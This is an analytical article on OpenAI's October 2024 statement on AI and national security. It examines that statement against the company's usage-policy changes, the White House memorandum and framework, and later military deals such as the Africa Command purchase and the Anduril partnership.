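# OpenAI's October 2024 statement on AI and national security

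## OpenAI's military-use rules and the White House memorandum, up to October 2024

OpenAI published a short post, *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*, on 24 October 2024, the same day the White House released its first National Security Memorandum on AI. OpenAI presented the post as a response to the memorandum. The post describes the values and internal review the company would use to decide which national-security work to take on.

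Two sets of rules form the background to the October 2024 statement. One is OpenAI's usage policies, its public rules on what customers may do with its models, which the company had loosened in January 2024. The other is the White House memorandum and a companion framework that barred government agencies from certain uses of AI.

### The January 2024 rewrite of the usage policies

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, published that month, the words "military and warfare" seemed to rule out any official use by the Department of Defense or another country's military. It is hard to know how firmly OpenAI would have applied the ban, since in 2023 the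 company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it as the Pentagon's interest grew.

In the rewrite, OpenAI replaced those words with a general instruction not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first said the company wanted a few universal principles that ordinary users could remember. In a later email he added that OpenAI wished to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", and he named a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wrote that the new text was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". This later explanation implies that the old wording had stood in the way of work OpenAI wanted to do.

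Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the models to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. In another comment that month, he listed "communications surveillance" as a forbidden use, but OpenAI did not include it in the prohibitions it repeated in October.

Three outside experts objected to the change. Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She thought the company was now judging uses by whether they were legal rather than whether they were safe. Because much of warfare is lawful, a policy based on legal compliance permits many military uses, and she expected the errors and biases of language models to make military operations less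 precise and increase civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, suggested that the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI free to support command and control systems as long as it did not help build the weapons themselves. She called that distinction disingenuous, since a weapon works only as part of the larger system that directs it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the change came while AI-assisted targeting was under way in Gaza and that the vague new language revealed little about enforcement.

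The critics relied on the policy's wording, and none of them pointed to a particular military project that the change had allowed. Suchman seems to have been right about the wording. The old rule excluded military activity as a category, so an army's supply planning was off limits even if it hurt no one directly. The new rule was based on harm, and supply planning easily passes that test. The October 2024 statement lists logistics and translation as work OpenAI might do.

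### Access through Microsoft's cloud

OpenAI's usage policies governed its own customers, but the Defense Department could also get the same models through Microsoft. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sold access to them through its Azure cloud on its own terms. In June 2023, seven months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, Microsoft opened this service to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for US public agencies. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) listed the Defense Department among those customers. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed to Bloomberg that the center would experiment with the models.

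According to Microsoft's announcement, the models stayed in the company's commercial cloud. An agency kept its application and data in Azure Government and sent only its queries to the model, across Microsoft's encrypted network. Microsoft promised not to train models on the data. Customers who met extra criteria could apply to change the content filters and switch off the logging of prompts and answers, and Microsoft recommended that government customers apply.

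In April 2024, journalists found slides from an October 2023 Pentagon training seminar that raised the question of whether OpenAI's or Microsoft's rules governed military use of OpenAI's tools. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* described one in which Microsoft proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems. These systems give commanders an overview of a fight and help them coordinate artillery, air strikes and troops. Microsoft said that it had pitched the idea but had not begun such work, and that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a Microsoft contract. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeous, said that the company had no part in the presentation and no partnerships with defense agencies for the use of its models. That could be true even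 if the Pentagon was using the models through a contract with Microsoft.

In early 2026 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure in 2023, while the ban was in force. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access. At least part of this was public at the time, although the word "workaround" in Gizmodo's account, *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, suggests something hidden. Bloomberg had reported one defense center's plan to run experiments before they began. WIRED's sources added that tests had taken place.

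By October 2024 the Defense Department's route to OpenAI's models through Microsoft was well established. In May, as DefenseScoop reported, Microsoft put GPT-4 into a top-secret cloud with no connection to outside networks, for the department's use. In September the Pentagon's information-technology agency approved Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service for sensitive but unclassified work. Approvals for secret and top-secret work followed in early 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

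### New people, and reports of a sales effort

On 13 June 2024, OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, had joined its board and would sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee. The company gave cybersecurity as the reason, saying he would help it protect its models and data and learn how AI could help others detect attacks. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded on X, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," as Roytburg (2024) reported in Fortune.

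Katrina Mulligan came to lead OpenAI's national-security work with government. The Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Katrina Mulligan*, lists her last government post as chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army, after senior jobs at the Defense and Justice Departments and on the National Security Council staff. Sasha Baker, acting under secretary of defense for policy in 2023, became head of national security policy, the title she holds in Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). A timeline on the website Claw Times puts Mulligan's arrival in February 2024 and Baker's in August. These dates may be unreliable, because the timeline differs from the Aspen biography on Mulligan's previous job. The hires matter because the October 2024 statement gave OpenAI's National Security team a leading part in reviewing proposed work.

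A week before the statement, Fortune ran a column by Lazzaro (2024), *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*. OpenAI's hiring of Dane Stuckey, the security chief of the defense software company Palantir, prompted the column. Lazzaro acknowledged that this might be just another hire, but cited other signs of OpenAI's interest in military work. Forbes had reported that OpenAI was working with Carahsoft, a contractor that resells technology to the government, in the hope of winning Defense Department business. In August, Microsoft and Palantir had agreed to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments. The Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. None named OpenAI, though Lazzaro noted that another firm's contract could include its work. The evidence was circumstantial,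 but all of it suggested that OpenAI was moving toward military work, and the company confirmed that general direction in its October 2024 statement.

### The National Security Memorandum

President Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, followed from an executive order on AI that he had signed a year earlier. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, introduced the memorandum at the National Defense University. Sullivan said that governments had largely developed space flight, the internet and nuclear technology, whereas private companies had led the development of AI. Much of the memorandum is therefore a plan for the government to obtain privately built models.

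The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has three objectives:

- The United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- The government should harness powerful AI, with safeguards, for national security.
- The United States should work with allies on a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally.

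The orders under the second objective mattered most for a company in OpenAI's position. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and the group had 210 days to recommend changes to the federal purchasing rules. The changes were to speed up acquisition "while maintaining appropriate checks" and simplify the process so that firms without experienced contracting teams could compete. Both offices also had to stay in regular contact with AI companies and investors. Agencies that used AI on national security systems (roughly, the computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified information) had to approve new AI tools faster.

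The memorandum requires any use of AI to respect democratic values "with regard to transparency, human rights, civil rights, civil liberties ...". The White House also cited these values as a reason for moving fast, arguing that democratic norms would erode worldwide if the United States lost its technological lead. OpenAI made much the same argument in its statement that day.

The White House wanted the government to "proactively enable the co-development and co-deployment" of AI with selected partners. The Defense Department had 150 days to study whether this was feasible and to draw up a list of possible partner countries. Defense and intelligence agencies also had to examine the obstacles to sharing models with allies.

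### The White House framework

The memorandum left the detailed limits to a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It applied to the intelligence agencies and to other agencies when they used AI as part of a national security system. These agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

1. profile, target or track people solely because they exercise legally protected rights, such as free speech or assembly;
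2. unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
3. unlawfully disadvantage people over characteristics such as race, sex, disability or religion;
4. infer someone's emotional state from data about them, unless there is a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting government staff;
5. infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone;
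6. estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike, without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
7. make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country;
8. circulate intelligence analysis that rests solely on AI output, without a sufficient warning to the reader;
9. remove the human from actions critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

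Several of the framework's prohibitions had exceptions or a limited scope. The clearest case is casualty estimation, in which military planners work out before an attack how many civilians are likely to be nearby and how many it might kill. The framework let them use AI for this if the system had been rigorously tested for that use throughout its life and the trained staff responsible for the estimates supervised it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The nuclear rule had no such exception. It required a human to stay involved in the steps that inform and carry out the president's decision about using nuclear weapons, but AI could still supply information.

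A "high-impact" category, less restricted than the prohibited uses, covered AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger rights, safety or national security. Examples include tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies could use AI in these ways if they first weighed benefits against risks, tested the system in realistic conditions, trained its operators and arranged human oversight. They had 180 days to start following these practices, which put the deadline in April 2025, three months after Biden left office. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national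 security. Each waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed on the same grounds.

Autonomous weapons are in neither list. The White House deferred to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, for those weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the revised version, centrally requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon must also test the hardware and software rigorously, and some systems need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

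The directive sets procedures, though people sometimes mistake it for a ban. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that it does not cover early research. As the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, it also does not apply to the CIA, although the CIA has flown armed drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that the Trump administration's memorandum of June 2026, which replaced NSM-25, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

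Nobody outside the government could enforce these rules in court, because a footnote to the framework and a clause at the end of NSM-25 rule out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States or its officials. Compliance depended on each agency's officers and on reports passed up to the White House. Klepper (2024), in *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*, reported for the Associated Press that Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said the policy did "not go nearly far enough" and that the organization complained that agencies would "police themselves".

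The rules also bound agencies, not their suppliers. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the framework as applying primarily to "the government, rather than the private sector". The framework applied to OpenAI's models only when an agency used them on a national security system, and the agency then had to test them and could grant itself waivers. A company that supplied a model for one of the nine forbidden purposes would not have broken any rule in the framework. The framework also did not stop a company from refusing work that the government allowed itself. Any such refusal by OpenAI had to come from its own usage policies, its contracts, or the review it announced that day.

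## What the statement of 24 October 2024 says

The October 2024 statement is about 650 words long, and most of it is opinion. OpenAI uses the phrase "we believe" seven times. It says the post describes how it is "currently thinking" about national security, which leaves it free to change its position later. Few sentences restrict anyone, and most of those are in the middle, under the heading "Our policies and values".

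The sentences fall into four kinds, which bind OpenAI to different degrees.

| Kind of sentence | Example from the post | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Democracies should continue to lead AI development | No single project could |
| Value | AI should safeguard human rights | A project that damages those rights, though people will disagree about where damage begins |
| Prohibition | Nobody may use OpenAI's technology to develop weapons | A customer who uses it to develop one |
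| Procedure | Two teams lead a review of each potential use | A use that goes ahead without review |

OpenAI's statement lists the company's values, and the description of one value includes one of its prohibitions.

### From democratic values to defense work

OpenAI opens by welcoming the White House memorandum, NSM-25, for its guardrails and its attention to chips, power generation and data centers. More chips, power and data centers would help OpenAI's own business. In Brookings' May 2024 webinar *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that finding enough energy and building the data centers both looked hard.

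The main argument follows, in roughly these steps:

1. People can use AI to strengthen democratic values or to undermine them.
2. Democracies should therefore lead its development, guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights.
3. A democratic vision for AI is essential if its benefits are to reach people broadly, which is OpenAI's mission.
4. Supporting American and allied efforts to advance AI democratically is therefore essential to that mission.

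On defense, OpenAI says that countries that share these values should understand how AI, with proper safeguards, can "protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict".

OpenAI offers evidence only for its claim that some national-security work fits its mission, and that evidence is a short list of its current projects. The first step hardly needs an argument. The second step depends on the unstated premise that whoever leads in building AI will largely decide how the world uses it. Altman had defended this premise three months earlier in a Washington Post op-ed, which Ma (2024) summarized for Fortune in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. Altman warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over user data and build new cyberweapons of their own. He saw a choice between a democratic future and an authoritarian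 one, with "no third option".

OpenAI also assumes that American leadership and broadly shared benefit go together. They might, but the United States could also lead and keep the most capable systems for itself and its friends. OpenAI does not mention this tension in the October post, though Altman had acknowledged it at Brookings. He said OpenAI was "clearly on the side of the US and our allies" but also wanted the technology to benefit people who live under governments it disagrees with. He said the company debated this constantly and had no answer. The trade-offs he cited were where to build data centers and where to block access to its services.

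The statement also assumes that the American government will use AI democratically. But the argument's first step applies inside democracies too, since an elected government can use AI to monitor its critics. Later commentators criticized the same assumption when responding to statements OpenAI made in 2025. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, questioned whether close partnership with Washington was the best way to advance democratic AI while American democracy was faltering. Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) called the company's strategy "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it combines trade policy with the power of the American state.

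The assumptions are not absurd, since someone who distrusts the American government may still prefer its lead to China's. But that comparison at most justifies doing some work for the United States, and is almost no help in deciding which work. OpenAI relies on its values, prohibitions and review to decide that.

### The four values

On democratic values, the statement says OpenAI wants people to develop and use AI in ways that promote freedom, protect individual rights and foster innovation, and that this will take "tangible steps to democratize access to the technology". A reviewer could cite individual rights to turn down software that helps police identify government critics, but wider access to AI has little bearing on whether to accept an air force contract.

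OpenAI defines safety as protecting people from harm. It wants AI to reduce risks, improve security and safeguard human rights, and it says it rigorously evaluates every potential application against this goal. OpenAI does not mention reliability, although in January one of Heidy Khlaaf's main worries about military use was that language models make errors. Even a system with an admirable purpose could get people killed if it mistook an ambulance for an army truck.

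OpenAI describes responsibility as using AI for the common good, and says that its policies prohibit using AI "to cause harm or infringe on basic rights". This is broader than the three prohibitions it states a few lines earlier. Censorship, for instance, can violate a basic right without injuring anyone, destroying property or involving a weapon. OpenAI does not list the rights it considers basic.

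OpenAI says accountability requires oversight, clear usage guidelines and ethical standards, especially when governments use AI. A government customer would presumably need written rules and someone to supervise the system, but OpenAI does not say who that would be. An agency's lawyers, a court, a legislature and OpenAI would each supervise differently.

These values can conflict. For example, a project might improve a country's security but reduce its citizens' privacy. OpenAI does not rank the values or say whether it would reject a proposal for failing just one of them.

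### The prohibitions and the review

OpenAI states its main limits in one sentence: its usage policies prohibit anyone from using its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". "Anyone" includes armed forces, and the sentence has no exception for lawful or defensive purposes. OpenAI had already added these rules to its usage policies in January 2024 and could change them there without changing the post. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists eleven changes to the policies and their predecessors between February 2021 and January 2024.

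The October sentence is also narrower than the January rules, because it leaves out using weapons and breaking into computer systems. The omission probably made no difference to customers, since the changelog shows no new version of the policies until 29 January 2025. But someone who read only the post would have thought the limits narrower than they were.

The internal review is the most concrete new information in the post. OpenAI says it spent several months developing a framework for assessing national-security partnerships. Its Product Policy and National Security teams lead a "formal process" that checks each potential use against both the company's policies and its values, so a proposal could comply with the policies and still be rejected. OpenAI also promises a rigorous internal review of any future national-security work.

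The protection the review offers depends on details that OpenAI does not give. It does not say who settles a disagreement between the two teams, whether the board's Safety and Security Committee sees the result, or whether the teams look again when a customer finds a new use for a model it already has. The last point matters because a ministry may buy general access to a chatbot for office work and later try it on something else.

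The review may also have involved a conflict of interest. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024), published the day after the post, described Katrina Mulligan as OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, so the people who sought government work may have helped judge it. Product Policy's part in the review might reduce this conflict, but only if that team could block a project.

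### The work OpenAI names

OpenAI names three partners to show that national-security work can fit its mission. One is DARPA, which was working with the company to help defenders protect critical networks. In January a spokesperson had described the aim more specifically as new tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure and industry depend on. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* reproduces the remarks.

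The US Agency for International Development, which ran much of America's foreign aid, was using ChatGPT to reduce its staff's administrative work. According to FedScoop, which covers federal technology, the agency was the first customer for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. The Trump administration later dismantled the agency.

OpenAI's partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the third partner, concerned biology, although the laboratory is best known for nuclear weapons. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2024) described a planned study of how well GPT-4o, a model that can take in speech and images, helps people do hands-on laboratory work. Experts and novices would attempt standard tasks such as growing cells or inserting foreign genetic material into an organism. The researchers would measure how much the model improved their accuracy and the share of tasks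 they completed. The tasks are safe and stand in for more complex ones that could also serve a weapons program.

None of these projects puts a model near a decision to use force. They support OpenAI's claim that some security work is compatible with its mission, but they reveal little about how the company would treat a harder proposal.

OpenAI gives scientific research, logistics, translation and summarization, and work to "study and mitigate civilian harm" as examples of what it could do in the future. Some of these are closer to combat than they may sound. An army's logistics include moving ammunition. Work on civilian harm could mean reviewing past strikes or estimating how many people the next one will kill, and the White House framework restricted the latter use.

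### Allied countries

OpenAI extends its offer beyond the United States. It refers to "allied efforts", "democracies", "countries that share these values" and "allied countries" as though these were the same group. They overlap, but the United States designates Egypt and Qatar as major non-NATO allies, and neither is a democracy. Ireland is a democracy but has no military alliance with the United States. OpenAI does not name any allies or say how a country would qualify or who would decide.

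For comparison, Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) lists the governments that could use its Llama models for national security. From late 2024 they included Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes group. In 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and European Union institutions. Such a list shows outsiders who is included, but not why. In July 2026, OpenAI addressed the question of who qualifies, writing that alliance or partner status "is not enough on its own".

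OpenAI says that the new White House framework "opens up the potential" for more work in the United States and allied countries. The post leaves another gap here, because the framework bound only American agencies. If a foreign defense ministry bought the same model, none of the framework's prohibitions, tests or waiver rules would apply to it. Unless the ministry had good rules of its own, only OpenAI's policies and review would be left to prevent misuse.

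### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose an allied defense ministry wants to summarize maintenance reports from its bases. Summarization is on OpenAI's list of possible work, and the task harms no one, destroys nothing and develops no weapon. OpenAI would allow it if the ministry's country qualified and the proposal passed review. It is less certain that OpenAI would allow a project to summarize private messages that a spy agency has intercepted, because that would raise questions about individual rights even though summarization is on the list.

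OpenAI prohibits all customers from using its models to develop weapons, which includes asking a model to help design a munition. The prohibition makes no exception for defense, so it also covers munitions meant to shoot down incoming missiles.

The hard case is an army that wants a model to read surveillance reports and rank possible targets, with an officer approving or rejecting each one. A week before the statement, Lazzaro had made the general point that models could directly support deadly operations without functioning as weapons. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from the same month, examines the use of foundation models (large, general-purpose models like OpenAI's) in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. It argues that debates over AI and national security have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected these uses, which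 may lead to further civilian harm.

OpenAI could defend accepting the project on the grounds that the model produces a list, a human makes the decision, and nobody develops a weapon. A better ranking might also spare civilians, which would fit OpenAI's proposed work on civilian harm. But the army wants the list so that it can kill the people and destroy the buildings on it. In ordinary English, a person who knowingly supplies such a list helps to harm people. Lucy Suchman objected to the January policy on the grounds that a weapon works only as part of the larger system that directs it, and her objection applies directly here.

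OpenAI does not define "harm people", and neither of the obvious definitions works well. If every contribution to harm counts, the prohibition also covers logistics for an army at war, which OpenAI might want to support. A definition limited to direct harm would rarely restrict a language model, which almost always acts through a person or another machine. OpenAI must therefore have had an intermediate standard in mind or left its reviewers to find one. It also does not say whether lawfully killing an enemy soldier in wartime counts as harm.

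Altman had appeared reluctant to settle such questions. At the Brookings event, Michael O'Hanlon, a defense scholar there, asked him about a defensive swarm of robotic vehicles that could use AI to shoot down crewed North Korean aircraft. Altman called it a gray area and said, "I hope this is never an OpenAI decision", adding that he would consult defense experts if it were. But a company that reviews every proposed use makes at least part of that decision whenever it approves or rejects a targeting project. OpenAI's July 2026 principles say that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", which readers could not have inferred from the October post.

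### What the post leaves out

Several subjects that one might expect in a policy on national security are missing:

- OpenAI does not mention surveillance, not even the kind its spokesperson had ruled out in January. The post's words about individual and basic rights might cover some surveillance, but they set no clear limit.
- It does not discuss autonomous weapons. The ban on developing weapons would stop a customer from designing an armed drone. It is less clear that it would stop one from connecting a model to a drone that already exists, and OpenAI sets no requirement for human control.
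- Intelligence agencies do not appear either, although translation and summarization are a large part of their analysts' work.
- OpenAI is silent about resellers. The Intercept's article concerned a document of 30 September 2024 in which US Africa Command justified buying Microsoft cloud services that included OpenAI's tools, for less than $15 million. The command, which oversees American military operations on the continent, called access to the tools "essential". OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft. On that view of what counts as a partnership, its review might never have covered the purchase.
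- The company does not undertake to publish the framework, its decisions or even the number of proposals it rejects. It says only that it wants to help set norms "with transparency and care". The White House required departments to keep unclassified public lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories they added, though the lists could have classified annexes.
- Nobody outside OpenAI has a part in the review. For high-impact uses, the White House asked agencies for an evaluation by someone not directly involved in developing the system, "to the extent practicable".
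- OpenAI attaches no consequences to a breach. Its usage policies, in their 2026 version, warn that users who break the rules may lose access. The post does not say whether OpenAI would cut off a military customer in the middle of an operation, or how it would discover a breach on a classified network it could not see.

The statement did not permit a use simply by leaving it out. OpenAI could have rejected a surveillance project based on its values, and its longer usage policies still applied to customers. But an outsider could not have predicted whether OpenAI would reject such a project, or checked its decision afterwards.

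### Whether a short statement was enough

OpenAI had reasons to keep the statement short. It had only a few government partners, and none of the projects it named involved the use of force. Detailed rules written then might have banned harmless work or missed the uses that later mattered. General values let reviewers consider a proposal nobody had foreseen, and employees and the public can easily remember them and quote them back at the company. Altman told the Brookings audience several times that questions of war were outside his expertise, which was a fair reason not to rush into rules about them.

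The White House published nine specific prohibitions and a list of high-impact uses on the same day as OpenAI's statement. OpenAI could have borrowed some of these or explained where it disagreed. Waiting for experience also has a drawback, because a company has less freedom to set limits once it depends on a customer's money. And experience improves a general policy only if someone records how the policy applies to particular cases. OpenAI may have kept such a record internally, but it did not promise to share one.

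The statement's lack of detail is easier to defend for its values than for its prohibitions. Few people expect a company to define freedom in a blog post. But OpenAI presented its prohibition on uses that "harm people" as a rule, and it had known since January that the phrase's meaning was disputed. It could have clarified the phrase with two or three examples, including one about targeting, in perhaps a hundred more words.

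## How observers received the statement, and the first deals that tested it, 2024 to 2025

Few news outlets covered OpenAI's October 2024 statement, and those that did mostly summarized it. Journalists and researchers commented much more on AI companies' military work in general, especially once there were contracts. Two deals from late 2024 bear directly on the limits OpenAI had set: a purchase by US Africa Command and a partnership with the defense company Anduril.

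### Press coverage of the statement

The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* opened with OpenAI's insistence that the United States keep its lead in AI. Most of the article quotes or paraphrases the post. Near the end, it reported that some experts doubted OpenAI would keep to its values, given recent changes in its leadership and its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. It did not name the experts, but their doubt is serious because OpenAI's own staff run the review, and a company under more pressure to earn money might judge a paying customer more leniently.

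MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves To Support Federal Agencies, Prevention Of Cyberattacks*, written for the advertising trade, presented OpenAI's statement as a move from serving consumers and brands to serving government. That exaggerates the change, since the company was already working with DARPA and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

The Intercept's 25 October article was the most critical and compared OpenAI's values with an actual purchase. Neither The Intercept nor The Hill examined how the internal review would work.

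Comment on the wider trend was easier to find. Lazzaro's column predated the post. A month after it, Hays (2024) reported in the Fortune article *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* that the leading developers of generative AI were starting or deepening relationships with the Defense Department.

### The Africa Command purchase

US Africa Command wanted to buy Microsoft's Azure cloud services, including the OpenAI tools sold with them, without considering other suppliers. In a document dated 30 September 2024, which The Intercept later obtained, the command said it needed advanced AI for search, language processing, machine learning and "unified analytics for data processing", and that only Azure could meet its needs. Without Microsoft's AI tools, it expected to have trouble drawing "actionable insights from vast amounts of data", which could delay decisions and slow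 its response to threats. It described its mission as supporting African partners and joint exercises.

The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the request under the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud-computing program. The price of less than $15 million covers all the cloud services, so the share spent on OpenAI's tools is unknown. The Intercept called the deal the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's products by a combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American military operations.

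Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized the January policy change and was by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the tools were "highly inaccurate and consistently fabricate outputs". She found it alarming that the command believed they would improve accuracy. "Consistently" may be too strong, but even a few summaries with invented facts are a problem for an analyst who cannot tell which ones they are. OpenAI's reviewers could have applied all four of the company's values without asking whether the tools were reliable.

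The Intercept itself objected to the customer, arguing that the command's links to coups, civilian killings and torture seemed incompatible with the values OpenAI had just published. One of its examples was a 2018 drone strike in Somalia. The command announced that the strike had killed five terrorists and no civilians, but a secret military investigation found that it had killed at least three civilians, including a woman and her four-year-old daughter.

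The Intercept's account does not connect OpenAI's tools to a strike, and the command's document has little detail about how the command would use them. But the Somalia case shows why data analysis for such a command is more sensitive than office work. OpenAI had promised to evaluate each "use case", and it is unclear whether a customer's past conduct would be part of that evaluation.

OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no partnership with the command. The ban on harmful uses applied to "anyone" using OpenAI's technology, which on its face includes Microsoft's customers. But the review may not have covered this sale. OpenAI described it as a way to assess potential partnerships and "any work we do in this space", and its reply to The Intercept implies that a sale by Microsoft is neither.

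OpenAI could have reviewed the purchase only if it had learned of it in advance and had the power to block it or attach conditions. Africa Command requested the purchase, another Pentagon agency approved it, and Microsoft was the seller. Microsoft had said in April that its own usage policies would govern such contracts.

The review therefore probably did not cover models resold by Microsoft. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to refer military requests to it, or told readers that the review excluded such sales. It did neither in the October post, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI checked every national-security use of its models.

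### The Anduril partnership

On 4 December 2024, six weeks after the statement, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril to protect American and allied troops from drones. Anduril's products include autonomous drones and Lattice, a software platform that combines battlefield data. The partnership was closer to the use of force than any project OpenAI had named in October. MIT Technology Review interpreted the October post as one step in a longer shift toward military work, which the new partnership continued.

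In their joint announcement, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies said they would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. The models would help operators make sense of urgent information, so that defenses could better "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". An Anduril spokesperson said in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* that OpenAI's tools would work within Lattice and help operators assess drones "more quickly and accurately". The companies did not disclose the price.

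Some OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes their messages, which the Washington Post had reviewed. The employees asked for more transparency, doubted that the company could confine its models to defense against drones, and asked how it would prevent the models from being used against crewed aircraft. One employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about the company's reputation. Others supported the deal.

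Executives replied that the work was solely defensive. They also argued that democratically elected governments should have the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. This objection was fair, since the partnership was meant to protect allied forces as well as American ones. It also exposed a weakness in the October statement, which had treated allies and democracies as the same group.

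Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that Google DeepMind employees had made a similar protest that summer, signing a letter against military work. It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had agreed in November to supply its models to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir.

### Whether the Anduril deal broke the October rules

The partnership fits OpenAI's safety value, which the company had defined as protecting people from harm, because a drone that gets past a base's defenses can kill the people inside. The deal is harder to reconcile with the prohibitions. Executives defended it by distinguishing defense from offense, a distinction that does not appear in the prohibitions.

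The sentence in OpenAI's October statement that barred anyone from using its technology to destroy property made no exception for self-defense. Shooting down an enemy drone destroys property, though few people would want OpenAI to object to it. Either OpenAI read an exception into the sentence, or it decided that using a model to inform the person who shoots down a drone does not count as using it to destroy property.

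The ban on developing weapons raises a similar difficulty. Some counter-drone systems jam a drone's radio link and may not be weapons in the ordinary sense. Others fire guns or missiles, so they are weapons. The companies did not say which kinds OpenAI's models would support. If a model makes a missile-armed system faster and more accurate, OpenAI has helped improve a weapon, at least on Lucy Suchman's view that a weapon includes the system that directs it. OpenAI's best answer is that the model only helps an operator understand what is in the sky.

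The announcement listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning conventional aircraft with crews, among the threats to American and allied forces. Its stated focus was on drones, where harm to people seems least likely because nobody is aboard, but the employees who asked about crewed aircraft had reason to. Altman had called nearly the same question a gray area when Michael O'Hanlon raised it at Brookings in May.

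The October rules allow the deal if they contain an unwritten exception for defense and apply only to direct harm. Read literally, the rules prohibit at least part of the deal. OpenAI could have settled much of the argument by publishing its reviewers' reasoning, which would also have met its employees' request for transparency.

### The 2025 Pentagon contract

Altman sounded much less hesitant in April 2025, when he said in a discussion with Paul Nakasone, the OpenAI board member and former NSA director, that the company had to take part in national security and was proud to. Two months later, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. According to OODA Loop, it was the first contract with the company to appear on the department's website.

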